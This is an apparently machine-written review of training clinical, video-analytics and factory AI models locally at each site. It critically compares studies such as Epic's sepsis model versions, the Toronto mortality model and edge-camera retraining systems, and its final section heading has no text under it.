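Few hospitals have 58,000 usable operations on record. The breathing-tube study tested a way to train a model across hospitals without sharing images. Researchers trained the model on about 50 X-rays at each hospital in turn, ending with the hospital that would use it. This form of continual learning reduced the average error to 10.6 mm, compared with 12.5 mm for fine-tuning at one hospital. *Week 262* of the Doctor Penguin newsletter reports that accuracy kept improving as more hospitals contributed. Two of the newsletter's three writers, Emma Chen and Pranav Rajpurkar, led the study.

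The comparison favours continual learning, because after 20 hospitals that model has trained on about 1,000 X-rays, while the fine-tuned one has trained on 50 local ones. The extra data may explain much of the gain. Pooling the images might work better still where the law allows it. *QuPID* (2026) adapted a search tool for medical images to three chest X-ray collections in turn, and whichever method it used, a version trained on all three together did better. Even the best result's error of 10.6 mm is sizeable for this task, because a tube only 2 cm above the carina could still appear to be in the correct range.

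How much data from other hospitals helps a model can depend on which hospitals supply it. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, studied 143,049 patients on the general medical wards of seven Toronto hospitals, five academic and two community. Their model predicted each day whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. Training it on all seven hospitals raised AUROC by an average of 0.04 at both types of hospital. Training it on only the two community hospitals worked about as well for those hospitals, with a gain of 0.05. The results varied by 0.03 to 0.04, too much to tell which approach was better, but they suggest that data from the academic hospitals added little for the community hospitals.

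Fine-tuning a model built for the hospital's own type helped at six of the seven hospitals. At the seventh, an academic hospital, the model worked best when the data from one other academic hospital was left out. Although both were academic, these two hospitals differed more than any other pair in their share of one patient group, which consisted mainly of people receiving palliative care. The model worked worst for this group, so the difference affected its predictions.

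*A Multisite Super Learner for Survival Prediction with Limited Target-Site Data* (2026) uses a small local sample to decide how much weight each other site's data should get. The method matched or beat the comparison method at 9 of 10 sites, and did best where the training data included a similar site. Its advantage depends on the sites differing in how patients' measurements relate to their outcomes, which is hard to know in advance. In the COVID-19 study, training on all four trusts' data did not help. Borrowed single-trust models had a higher average AUROC than the combined model at three trusts and about the same at Birmingham.

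### Performance elsewhere after adaptation

The Toronto study has the clearest evidence that adapting a model to some hospitals can make it worse at others. As Subasri and colleagues fine-tuned the model on more community-hospital data, its performance at the academic hospitals steadily declined. The two types of hospital already differed before fine-tuning, since models trained at academic hospitals transferred well to community ones but not the other way round.

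This loss doesn't affect a community hospital that uses its version only on its own patients. It becomes a problem if a vendor gives that version to another hospital, or if the community hospital starts admitting patients like those at the academic centres, for example after a merger.

PERISCOPE's results support the same conclusion. When the team instead developed the model at Radboud or Oost-Limburg and tested it at the other two hospitals, local retraining brought similar gains. Because developing and retraining a model followed the same procedure, each hospital's version probably ranks patients less well at the other hospitals than those hospitals' own versions do. The versions also rely on different inputs. Only one input, whether the operation was a high-risk procedure, was important at all three hospitals.

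The COVID-19 study did not retest its fine-tuned models at the trusts that had supplied them. Yang and colleagues recognised that the models could lose what they had learned in earlier training and used small training steps to limit this, but did not report whether this worked. Adapters may reduce the loss. *CARL-CXR* (2026) trained adapters for a chest X-ray model on one hospital's images and then on another's. AUROC on the first hospital's images fell by only 0.012. However, the system has to select an adapter for each image, and it selected the correct one 75% of the time.

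### Patient groups and calibration

None of the four studies reports whether adaptation made the model better or worse for particular groups of patients. The PERISCOPE team came closest, checking the final versions in detail. At Radboud and Oost-Limburg, every group large enough to test had an AUROC above 0.70. At Leiden, the AUROC was 0.66 for emergency surgery and 0.68 for patients who already had an infection, and in both groups the model was no more useful than treating everyone or no one. The team did not report the same figures from before retraining, so readers cannot tell which groups gained at the two receiving hospitals. The records also had no information on ethnicity or income.

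Subasri and colleagues compared age groups when they moved a model from community to academic hospitals without adapting it. For patients aged 65 or over, AUROC fell by 0.05. For younger patients it rose by 0.07, but the area under the precision-recall curve fell by 0.26. For a rare outcome like death in younger patients, this fall probably means many more false alarms for each death predicted, although the AUROC alone would suggest an improvement. The paper does not report results by age group for the fine-tuned versions.

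Yang and colleagues report averages for each trust, and the two summaries of the breathing-tube study give only averages across all its hospitals. Averages can hide errors that cancel out. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) tested a method that gives each patient a set of possible outcomes, chosen so that the sets include the true outcome for a fixed share of patients. Adjusting the sets for missing measurements improved the results when the researchers pooled many intensive-care units. Within individual hospitals, the gain shrank for all three models tested, and for one of them the adjustment made the results worse. The sets had missed the true outcome too often at one hospital and too rarely at another, and these errors offset each other in the pooled figures.

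Of the three studies that predict a risk, only the PERISCOPE study reports calibration. This omission is most serious in the Toronto study, which gave deaths extra weight in training because they were rare. Such weighting can help a model recognise deaths, but it tends to inflate the predicted risks, which is why van der Meijden and colleagues avoided rebalancing their data. Staff in Toronto could use such a model to rank patients, but they could not assume its risk percentages were accurate.

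### Updating during the pandemic

The Toronto team also tested repeated updating by replaying the period from March 2019 to August 2020 one day at a time. A drift alarm compared patients from the last 14 days with earlier ones, and did not need data on who had died. When the alarm went off, the team trained the model on recent records. This worked better than updating at fixed intervals or leaving the model unchanged.

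The size of the benefit during the pandemic is unclear. The paper gives an AUROC gain of 0.44, which is almost certainly a misprint. AUROC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, barely above chance. In the same paper, training across hospitals raised AUROC by only 0.04 or 0.05. The team also tried many settings for the alarm and the updates, apparently on the same 18 months used to measure the benefit. Settings chosen that way look better than they would in a new period.

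Training for longer at each update caused forgetting, as well as overfitting, in which a model learns accidental details of its training cases. Training on all patients was more effective than training only on those whose outcomes the model had predicted correctly, or only on those it had flagged.

### What old records cannot show

The Toronto study replayed past patient data to simulate updating its model in April 2020. The model had never influenced these patients' care, so the replay left out the feedback that arises when staff act on a model's alerts. This omission makes repeated updating look safer than it may be. Subasri and colleagues list such feedback loops among the risks of continual learning.

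Old records are also more complete than the data a live model gets. Subasri and colleagues filled gaps in a patient's measurements with the previous value or, if there was none, with the next one. If a patient had a first blood test on day three, the result could appear in the data for day one, two days before a live model could receive it. The base and adapted models both had this advantage, so it may not affect the comparison between them, but it could make both look more accurate than they would be on a ward.

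A study can also remove differences in how hospitals record data. Yang and colleagues left out the type of oxygen device because the trusts coded it differently, and then left out oxygen saturation because it means little unless you know how much oxygen the patient is receiving. A hospital installing a model that uses those inputs would have to translate its codes into the model's, and a mistake in that translation would affect every prediction but could not have been revealed by the replay.

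Old records also can't show what clinicians will do with a prediction. *Precision perioperative AI*, a review of AI in anaesthesia, points out that even a very accurate model may fail if it fits badly into the hospital's software or produces too many alerts. Tests with clinicians can show part of how they will use a model. In *AI helps clinicians identify misplaced endotracheal tubes*, Morton reports on a study in which 18 clinicians made 14,400 readings of X-rays, some with AI and some without. They were better at spotting misplaced tubes with AI, especially the most dangerous ones, but they were reading images on a website rather than caring for patients.

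Live use can also bring benefits that a replay would miss. *Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals* reports that when the Oxford group tried its COVID-19 screening at the John Radcliffe Hospital, results arrived a median of 16 minutes before those of rapid tests and almost seven hours before those of laboratory tests.

A trial is needed to show whether patients do better. *Clinical and Economic Evaluation of a Real-Time Chest X-Ray Computer-Aided Detection System* is the protocol for a trial that randomly selects which groups work with a live detector of misplaced tubes. A trial of local adaptation would need to compare the base model with the adapted one, both in live use.

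## A deployed case: the sepsis model trained separately at each hospital

The Epic Sepsis Model, an alert for sepsis, shows what happens when hospitals use locally trained models. Its supplier, Epic Systems, makes records software for more than half of US hospitals. Version 1 of the model used the same formula everywhere, but hospitals can train version 2 on their own records. Both versions give each adult patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alert staff when the score passes a threshold chosen by the hospital. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 and more than 100 organisations were still using version 1, according to Epic figures reported in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

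### One formula for every hospital

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018. It is a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed coefficient and adds the results, so the same measurements produced the same score at any hospital. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021, a University of Michigan team tested the model on nearly 40,000 stays at its own hospital and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model raised an alert for almost one in five patients, and only 12% of those alerts were correct. It also missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study.

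Much of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis and its onset. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic counted patients whom hospitals billed for sepsis, and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal agencies use, and left out scores from after a clinician had acted. An alert may be correct but too late to help if doctors are already treating the patient.

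Version 1 used antibiotics as one of its inputs. A later Michigan study by Kamran and colleagues found that its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they counted only predictions made before treatment began (cited in Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026). The Michigan researchers suspected that some of the model's inputs reflected what doctors already believed, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024).

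Accuracy also varied between hospitals. Researchers compared version 1 at nine hospitals, using data from more than 800,000 patient visits between 2020 and 2022. The model was less accurate at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, as Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. All nine hospitals used the same formula, so local training could not have caused the differences. The researchers suggest that in sicker patients, sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems.

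### What version 2 changed

Epic released version 2 in November 2022 with several changes besides local training. The new version is a gradient-boosted tree model, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Epic developed it with data from three health systems and selected 66 inputs from 900 candidates. Epic also stopped using billing codes to define sepsis and adopted Sepsis-3, a research definition that requires both a suspected infection and failing organs.

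Mass General Brigham, a health system in the Boston area, trained its own version of Epic's sepsis model. Epic fixed the model's design, inputs and training settings. Hospital staff matched each input to the local records, then trained the model on about 250,000 visits from the first five months of 2023. As Dutta and colleagues describe it, this resembles retraining from scratch with a vendor's design. Wong and colleagues call the local step "fine-tuning". *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) describes it as reweighting the predictors. These descriptions leave it unclear how much of Epic's original model remains after local training.

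A local model can also cover several hospitals. Mass General Brigham trained one model for nine hospitals, including two small ones that accounted for under 6% of the visits in its evaluation. The model worked about as well at the small hospitals (AUROC 0.89) as at the system's large academic centres (0.88) and community hospitals (0.90).

### Results from six health systems

The three 2026 evaluations cover six health systems. Wong and colleagues studied 227,091 visits at four of them, all of which had trained version 2 locally and were using it for live alerts. The other two systems ran version 2 silently. Mass General Brigham used its local version, while Tufts Medicine, also in the Boston area, used Epic's "global" version without local training. All figures in the table use a form of the Sepsis-3 definition. The positive predictive values are for a threshold that catches about 60% of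 sepsis cases.

| Health system | Hospitals | Version 2 as used | Visits with sepsis | AUROC per patient | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 1 | Local, live | 4.1% | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 1 | Local, live | 6.4% | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 6 | Local, live | 3.5% | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1 | Local, live | 1.8% | 0.92 | 20% |
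| Mass General Brigham | 9 | Local, silent | 2.9% | 0.89 | 20% |
| Tufts Medicine | 3 | Global, silent | 3.3% | 0.86 | 14.5% |

Most alerts were false at every system. The model flagged four to eight patients in total for each one it caught who had sepsis. If an alert counts as correct only when sepsis begins within the next 12 hours, staff at Wong and colleagues' four systems would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case.

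MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. MetroHealth's staff would still have far fewer alerts to handle, since at these thresholds the model would flag about 5% of visits there, compared with 15% in Oregon and 19% at Michigan.

The threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan, 29 in Oregon, 35 at MetroHealth and 37 at Emory. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed many of the cases that a threshold of 14 catches. The scores aren't probabilities, so a score of 37 does not mean a 37% risk, and it may not mean the same thing in another hospital's version of the model.

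Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour of a visit if the patient has not yet had a blood count, because those scores vary too much. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. If they count as missed, the threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases at Michigan catches about 42% of all sepsis cases there. The size of this gap depends partly on how quickly a hospital can draw and process blood, which retraining the model can't change.

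### Differences between patients

Wong and colleagues think version 2 is better at detecting infections that patients already have when they arrive than those that begin in hospital. Sepsis began in the emergency department in 72% of cases at Emory and 60% at MetroHealth, the two systems with the highest AUROCs. The figures were 39% at Michigan and 44% in Oregon, where the patients were also sicker and stayed longer.

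Results within Mass General Brigham support this explanation because they all come from one model. Dutta and colleagues tested its predictions for the next eight hours and found an AUROC of 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Nearly all patients in intensive care are seriously ill, and AUROC tends to be lower when patients are similar to one another.

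Measured performance also depends on which patients are included. Two-thirds of the visits at Mass General Brigham were by people who went home from the emergency department, few of whom had sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.89 across all visits, but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. Much of its apparent performance therefore came from separating people who were well enough to go home from people who were not. The lower figure is more relevant to a hospital that wants the alert mainly for its wards.

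Tufts found a similar pattern by age. AUROC was 0.87 for patients under 34 and 0.75 for those over 69. At Epic's suggested starting threshold of 25, the model flagged about a third of the older patients who did not have sepsis, compared with under 1% of the younger ones.

### Three definitions of sepsis

Dutta and colleagues tested their local model on the same 198,494 visits under three definitions of sepsis. The model was trained using Sepsis-3, which is common in research. SEP-1 is used to report hospital quality to the US government, and the Adult Sepsis Event definition is used for public health surveillance. All three are based on infection and organ failure, but they use different signs and set the time of onset differently.

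| Definition | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Area under the precision-recall curve | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.24 | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.16 | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.11 | 1.4 hours |

Changing the definition moved the AUROC by 0.09, almost as much as the 0.10 gap between the best and worst of Wong and colleagues' four systems. Two hospitals that use different definitions could therefore report very different results for the same model.

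It isn't clear which definition of sepsis suits the model best. The area under the precision-recall curve is highest for Sepsis-3, but random guessing would score about the same as the sepsis rate, which varies with the definition. The model scores about 8 times that baseline for Sepsis-3 and about 13 times for SEP-1.

Wong and colleagues applied Sepsis-3 at all four systems, so a difference in the written definition can't explain their range. Differences in how doctors work still could, because a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if clinicians order a culture and give antibiotics. If doctors at one hospital do both more readily, more of its patients will meet the definition, even if the same number are ill.

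### One score per patient or every score

A patient who stays for several days gets hundreds of scores, and most evaluations reduce them to one. Tuttle and colleagues used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began for patients who had it, and the highest score of the whole visit for everyone else. This gave an AUROC of 0.86 across 31,951 visits at Tufts.

They then tested the predictions as staff would receive them. Every hour from the second hour of a visit, they took the highest score of the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. They calculated the AUROC for each hour and averaged the results, giving more weight to hours with more patients. The average was 0.62. The number of false alerts for each true one rose from 6 to 24.

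The per-patient method chooses which score to examine based on when sepsis began, which is information no nurse has. It also ignores any earlier false alarms for the same patient. Patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with it, so they had few chances to trigger a false alarm. The hourly method's result depends on how far ahead the researchers look. Tuttle and colleagues consider neither method sufficient alone.

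Length of stay may also explain part of the variation among Wong and colleagues' four systems. The typical patient received 93 scores at Michigan, 83 in Oregon, 16 at Emory and 11 at MetroHealth, and AUROC rose in that order. But the way of counting can't be the whole explanation, because the order was the same when the researchers judged every score by whether sepsis followed within 12 hours, with AUROCs from 0.75 to 0.85.

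Hospitals often silence further alerts about a patient for some hours after the first, which Wong and colleagues recommend to reduce the burden on staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the hourly AUROC fell to 0.53, barely above chance. Early false alarms were common in patients who later developed sepsis, and each one blocked later alerts that would have been useful. A hospital can therefore make the alerts less useful without changing the model.

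### How much local training contributed

Wong and colleagues compared both versions at the same hospitals by running version 1 silently beside version 2 at all four systems. Version 1 had AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84 and positive predictive values from 7% to 14%. Version 2 was better at every system, on every measure and at every threshold. An earlier study in MetroHealth's emergency department, by Currey and Tarabichi, found an AUROC of 0.90 for version 2 and 0.77 for version 1. These results give a hospital still using version 1 good reason to consider switching.

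The comparison between the two versions can't show how much of the gain came from local training, because they also differ in their design, inputs and the definition of sepsis they learned from. It also favoured version 2 by using the definition that version 2 had learned. Staff saw only version 2's alerts, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which then help the patient meet the Sepsis-3 definition and make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the switch, so this effect was probably small. It did not affect Mass General Brigham's AUROC of 0.89, because nobody there saw the scores.

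An Epic spokesperson told the health journalist Vaidya that the current model's localisation features address variability between sites, and cited the four-system study as independent validation. The gap between the best and worst AUROC narrowed from 0.19 with version 1 to 0.10 with version 2. But any of the other changes between the versions could have narrowed it, and a large gap remained even though all four systems had trained the model locally.

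Of the six systems, only Tufts tested version 2 without local training, and its results were within the range of the other five. But Tufts also had different patients and used a simpler measure of organ failure, so its results don't show that local training was useless. Tuttle and colleagues think a locally trained version would probably have done better there.

The AUROCs for individual predictions of sepsis within eight hours measure different things at Mass General Brigham and Tufts. They were 0.84 and 0.62 respectively, a gap that seems to favour local training much more strongly than the previous comparison. But the Tufts figure is an average of separate hourly results, which removes the easy comparisons between patients who have just arrived and those who have been in hospital for days.

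None of these studies ran the global and local copies of version 2 on the same patients, so they cannot isolate the effect of local training. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. A hospital could measure this effect by running both copies for a few months, without showing clinicians the alerts, before choosing one.

### Swapping models between German hospitals

Sun, Depraetere and colleagues (2022), most of whom worked for the health software company Dedalus, came closer to such a test in *Machine Learning–Based Prediction Models for Different Clinical Risks in Different Hospitals*. They used one design to train separate models for delirium, sepsis and sudden kidney injury at each of three German hospitals. The nine models ran live in the first half of 2021, and the software logged the data behind each prediction. The team could then run one hospital's model on another's live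 data.

At discharge, the locally trained models had an average AUROC of 0.942, close to the 0.948 they had achieved on old records. When the team swapped in models from the other hospitals, the average fell to 0.863. The largest drop, of about 0.2, came when a kidney-injury model from a specialist heart and diabetes centre received data from a general hospital in Stuttgart.

This is better evidence for local training than any comparison of Epic's two versions, because only the training hospital changed. But it may exaggerate the benefit. Each local model was compared with a model from one other hospital, while Epic's global version was trained on data from three health systems and may transfer better. The German models were also trained on the diagnosis codes that each hospital assigned at discharge, so part of a local model's advantage may come from fitting its own hospital's coding habits.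 That would raise its score without helping it find more sick patients.

The 0.94 figures also describe predictions made at the end of a stay, when the model has the most information and a warning is least useful. At the end of the first day, the average AUROC was 0.83.

### Four years without retraining

The live test lasted only about half a year. To study longer periods, a Dedalus team trained models on earlier records from two of the hospitals and tested them on records from later years (*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, 2024). The team trained the models for a community hospital in Nürtingen on records up to 2017 and tested them on patients from 2018 to 2021. It tested the models for the heart and diabetes centre on patients from 2019 to 2021.

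AUROC did not change significantly for any of the three conditions at either hospital, even during the pandemic. For sepsis in Nürtingen, it stayed between 0.95 and 0.97. A local model therefore does not always go out of date quickly. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues also found no decline, though they followed the model for less than six months.

Other measures were less steady. In Nürtingen, the share of patients who triggered a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, while the share with sepsis stayed at about 1.7%. Staff would have seen about 10 patients with alerts for every patient with sepsis, up from about 7. The model and its threshold had not changed, so the rise came from data drift. The team links it to the growing number of observations in each patient's record. There was no such rise at the heart centre.

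Calibration also shifted for sepsis and delirium, but not for kidney injury. This may be because the hospitals identified kidney injury from laboratory values, which are less likely to change than how staff assign diagnosis codes. The team found no significant loss of net benefit in any year and concluded that the models remained clinically useful. That may be right, but a nurse would probably notice nearly 50% more alerts.

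### From alerts to treatment

A model with disappointing accuracy can still improve care if staff act on its alerts. At a US children's health system, nurses in two emergency departments received alerts from a vendor's sepsis model that the health system had tailored for local use. An alert led staff to call a "sepsis huddle", a short meeting about the patient. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) reports that the model, evaluated with the alert threshold and timing used in practice, performed worse than the vendor's figures had suggested. The paper points to differences in patients, record-keeping and workflow as possible reasons. Nobody ran an untailored copy for comparison, so the drop is not evidence that tailoring harmed the model.

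Treatment nevertheless became faster. The average time to a first dose of intravenous fluid fell by 17 minutes, and the time to antibiotics fell from 112 to 102 minutes, though the latter result was of borderline statistical significance. The share of children with sepsis who died within 30 days fell from 6.1% (45 of 741) to 4.7% (52 of 1,114), which could be chance. The study compared periods before and after the alert began, so other improvements in care may have contributed. Staff also diagnosed sepsis in a larger share of visits in the later period. If the extra cases were milder, that alone would have lowered the death rate.

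MetroHealth has stronger evidence from a randomised study in its emergency department, published before Epic released version 2. Doctors and pharmacists saw the sepsis alert for some patients but not for others. MetroHealth reported that the patients whose alerts staff could see received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital. Version 1 ranked patients less accurately than version 2 does, but it still helped when the alert reached staff who were ready to act on it.

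Clinicians may also know about a risk before an alert flags it. When Sun and colleagues collected 134 responses to kidney-injury alerts in Stuttgart, staff called 34% of the alerts useful and 28% false, and said they already knew about the risk in the other 38%. Some of the alerts they called false were correct. Of 20 patients with a "false" alert who had since gone home, 4 had a diagnosis of kidney injury in their final records.

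For version 2 of the Epic model, the 2026 evaluations measured predictions and did not test whether patients did better.

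## Evidence from cameras, factories and local servers

The models at the German hospitals kept their AUROC for up to four years without retraining, but a small model that analyses video from a moving car can lose accuracy within seconds when the car enters a tunnel. Such models run on edge devices, which are computers at the site rather than in a data centre, like a server in a shop or the processor in a dashcam. Private footage can then stay on site, and results arrive without network delay.

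### Why small models need more retraining

Edge devices have limited computing power, so they usually run small models. In *RECL*, Khani, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues (2023) worked with a large object detector with 99 million weights and a small one with under a million. The large one does about 250 times as much calculation per image. A small model can't hold enough patterns to handle every street, season and time of day, so developers fit it to the scenes that one camera usually records. It becomes accurate in those conditions and less reliable outside them. According to Microsoft's *Don’t let data drift derail edge compute machine learning models*, accuracy can fall by up to 22% when live video drifts from the training data.

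How often a model needs updating depends on the camera. Khani and colleagues note that a traffic-light camera mostly needs a new model every few hours, when the light or weather changes. A camera in a moving car films new scenes far more often.

### Retraining a camera's model

*Ekya* (Bhardwaj, Xia and colleagues, 2022) retrains models on the same edge server that analyses the live video. The two jobs compete for the server's graphics processor (GPU), so Ekya estimates which cameras' models most need retraining. Its accuracy gain was 29% higher than that of a baseline scheduler, and the baseline needed four times as much GPU capacity to reach the same accuracy. These figures compare two ways of sharing the GPU, so they do not show how much accuracy the retraining itself added.

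RECL, which shares several authors with Ekya, added a library of earlier models, because similar scenes tend to recur. It works in 30-second rounds:

1. Each camera sends a sample of recent frames to a server.
2. A large "teacher" model labels the objects in those frames.
3. A selector picks ten promising models from the library, including models trained for other cameras.
4. The server tests these ten, the camera's current model and its last retrained model against the teacher's labels, then sends the camera the best one.
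5. The server retrains the chosen model on the new frames, giving more time to cameras whose accuracy is improving fastest.

In the tunnel example, an idealised version of this method recovered about a minute sooner than retraining alone. On 71 hours of driving video from YouTube, RECL was up to 9.0% more accurate than earlier systems at detecting objects and up to 7.4% more accurate at classifying images.

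With 30-second rounds, a camera could change models 2,880 times a day, and some of those models would come from other cameras. Testing the model it runs at noon may therefore be of little use in judging the one it runs a minute later.

### Labels from a larger model

These systems use a teacher model to label frames because people can't do it by hand every 30 seconds. The small model learns to imitate the teacher, including its mistakes. In an experiment with pictures of clothing, *Semi-Supervised Online Learning on the Edge by Transforming Knowledge from Teacher Models* (2025) found that a teacher biased towards three classes labelled far too many pictures as trousers, sandals or dresses.

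Khani and colleagues also used the teacher's labels to measure accuracy, so when the small model copies one of the teacher's errors, the answer counts as correct. If the teacher is right about 90% of objects and the small model agrees with it on 95%, the reported accuracy is 95%. The true accuracy could be anywhere from 85% to 95%, depending on whether the small model disagrees with the teacher where the teacher is right or where it is wrong.

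Developers can filter out some bad labels. *Robust Object Detection with Pseudo Labels from VLMs using Per-Object Co-teaching* (2025) builds on a method that trains two models together. Each model selects the examples whose labels best match its own predictions, since those labels are probably correct, and the other trains on them. This should work better on scattered errors than on a mistake the teacher model makes every time, because both models would learn that mistake.

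### Sharing models between cameras

Later systems try to reduce the computing needed for retraining. *ECCO* (He, Kossmann and colleagues, 2025) retrains one model for each group of cameras whose scenes are changing in similar ways. With three drones flying in formation, a shared model trained on one GPU did about as well as three separate models trained on three GPUs. In larger tests, ECCO was 6.7% to 18.1% more accurate than leading alternatives with the same resources. It also leaves fewer versions to check, although the groups change as the scenes change.

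Sharing models between cameras can put an unusual camera at a disadvantage. Suppose more training would raise accuracy by 10 points for each of four cameras that share a model, and by 15 points for a camera with its own model. A system that maximises total accuracy would keep training the shared model, because its gains add up to 40 points. The method of He and colleagues corrects for this by giving extra weight to whichever group has the lowest accuracy.

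*Responsive DNN Adaptation for Video Analytics against Environment Shift* (2025) presents MOCHA, which first tries to reuse or fine-tune a model on the device and leaves heavier retraining to the cloud. MOCHA improved accuracy during adaptation by up to 6.8%.

Drones and dashcams have much weaker processors than edge servers. Ramanujam, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Remembrall*, found that Ekya spent 84% of the processor's time on retraining when they ran it on a typical drone computer. Remembrall keeps two models on the device, a general one and one for the current scene. Every 30 seconds it pauses the analysis and trains a fresh copy of the general model on a few recent frames. It then moves the general model's weights 30% of the way towards the new ones if the scene resembles the last, but only 5% if it doesn't, so that a brief change of scene, such as a tunnel, has little lasting effect.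 Median accuracy on these devices was 18% to 45% higher than with RECL or Ekya, again measured against a teacher's labels.

Ramanujam and colleagues also found that, with so few frames, accuracy depends heavily on which ones are chosen. When they picked frames at random, accuracy varied by up to 38% across 100 trials that differed only in the random seed. Remembrall therefore selects frames that differ from one another and for which the general model's predictions are uncertain.

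### A fixed model that beat the retrained ones

In *DIALER*, the newest of these studies, Ryu, Wang and colleagues (2026) question whether cameras need constant retraining. They tested a compact model with 21 million weights, which its developers had trained on about 1.7 billion images with the help of a far larger model. With its weights fixed during use, the model was up to 16% more accurate than Ekya, RECL, MOCHA and a fourth retraining system, and it used 47% to 89% less GPU time.

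The retraining systems used an older, weaker model, so the comparison shows that a better base model can outperform a retrained weaker one, but not what retraining would add to the better model. The team also scored predictions against the labels supplied with four driving datasets, so the teacher's errors may have lowered the retrained models' scores.

The fixed model's average accuracy was 88.8%, but it recognised only 53.8% of trucks, compared with 98.4% of cars, and labelled 41% of trucks as cars. Trucks are rare in these videos, and if they make up 4% of objects, missing nearly half of them lowers the average by less than two points. Retraining on live video may not solve this problem, because Ryu and colleagues point out that rare objects appear too seldom in it for a model to learn much from them.

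The proposed remedy, DIALER, rechecks doubtful predictions with small correction models prepared in advance from public images. Truck accuracy rose to 72.5%, while car accuracy fell by 0.8 points. In a stream of 10,000 objects with 400 trucks and 6,500 cars, these changes would mean about 75 more trucks labelled correctly and about 52 more cars mislabelled. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the site uses the labels for.

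### Factories

*Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (Gu, Cook and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of factory retraining. Its writers all work for Liveline Technologies, which makes the system it describes. The system has run in automotive plants since 2023. Each product on each production line has two models. One predicts how the process will respond to the machine settings, and the other is trained on those predictions to recommend settings. The company manages more than 200 such pairs across 10 lines.

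Software checks each plant's models every week and starts an average of 3.2 retraining cycles per product each quarter. Changes to equipment or the process trigger 68% of these cycles, and falling performance triggers the rest. Each cycle compares several model designs and advances the best candidate, so a product's new model may be of a different type from the old one.

Only 78% of retrained models pass their tests on past production runs. A new model must also beat the current one overall and meet fixed minimum standards. These requirements guard against the build-up of small losses that Feng and colleagues simulated, though a model with a better overall score can still be worse on one measure. A conventional controller runs in parallel and takes over if the model fails.

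Gu and colleagues set the triggers for retraining separately at each plant, because a trigger that suits one plant may be too sensitive, or not sensitive enough, at another with older machines or different suppliers. The plants therefore differ both in their models and in when they retrain them.

Half of a new control model's score depends on how close it stays to the settings operators already use. When the company removed this criterion at one plant for six months, operators overrode 23% of the models. The paper reports a sample of 15 models, but 23% of 15 isn't a whole number, so it is unclear what the company counted.

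The company reports that process stability rose by 28% to 45% compared with no active control, and by 10% to 25% compared with a conventional controller. It measured stability as C_pk, the distance from the average output to the nearest permitted limit divided by three standard deviations. C_pk was already 2.63 without control, which puts the limit almost eight standard deviations from the average, so the improvement may have prevented few faulty parts. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of retraining, because it didn't include a version of the system that was never retrained. The company reports no safety incidents caused by the models and acknowledges that its figures come from internal dashboards rather than an outside audit.

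The products that factory inspection systems check also change. *Data Collection for Training Quality-Control AI in Carpet Manufacturing* (2026) explains that new yarn lots and dye batches alter what a normal carpet looks like, so a plant has to refresh its reference images on a schedule. *On-Device Continual Learning for Unsupervised Visual Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Manufacturing* (2025) describes the same problem with new product variants, and proposes updating the model inside the factory to keep production data private.

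Some designs automate the whole update. *Beyond Human Performance* (2026) describes a system for a drug maker's quality checks that compares six networks for telling bacteria from mould and automatically puts the best one into production. A drop in performance triggers retraining or replacement. *A Self-Evolving Defect Detection Framework for Industrial Photovoltaic Systems* (2026) describes a solar-panel inspection system that also retrains after drift, but it validates each new version before putting it into use and can return to an earlier one.

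Many factories lack the labelled data and expertise to retrain a model, according to *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026). Its method lets a quality engineer correct false alarms and missed defects by editing the model's stored examples. The weights stay the same, but the systems at two plants that make different corrections will flag different parts. The paper also estimates that a model with an AUROC of 99.6% would make 200 mistakes in 50,000 images. This estimate treats AUROC as accuracy, so the real number could be quite different.

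### What companies do not publish

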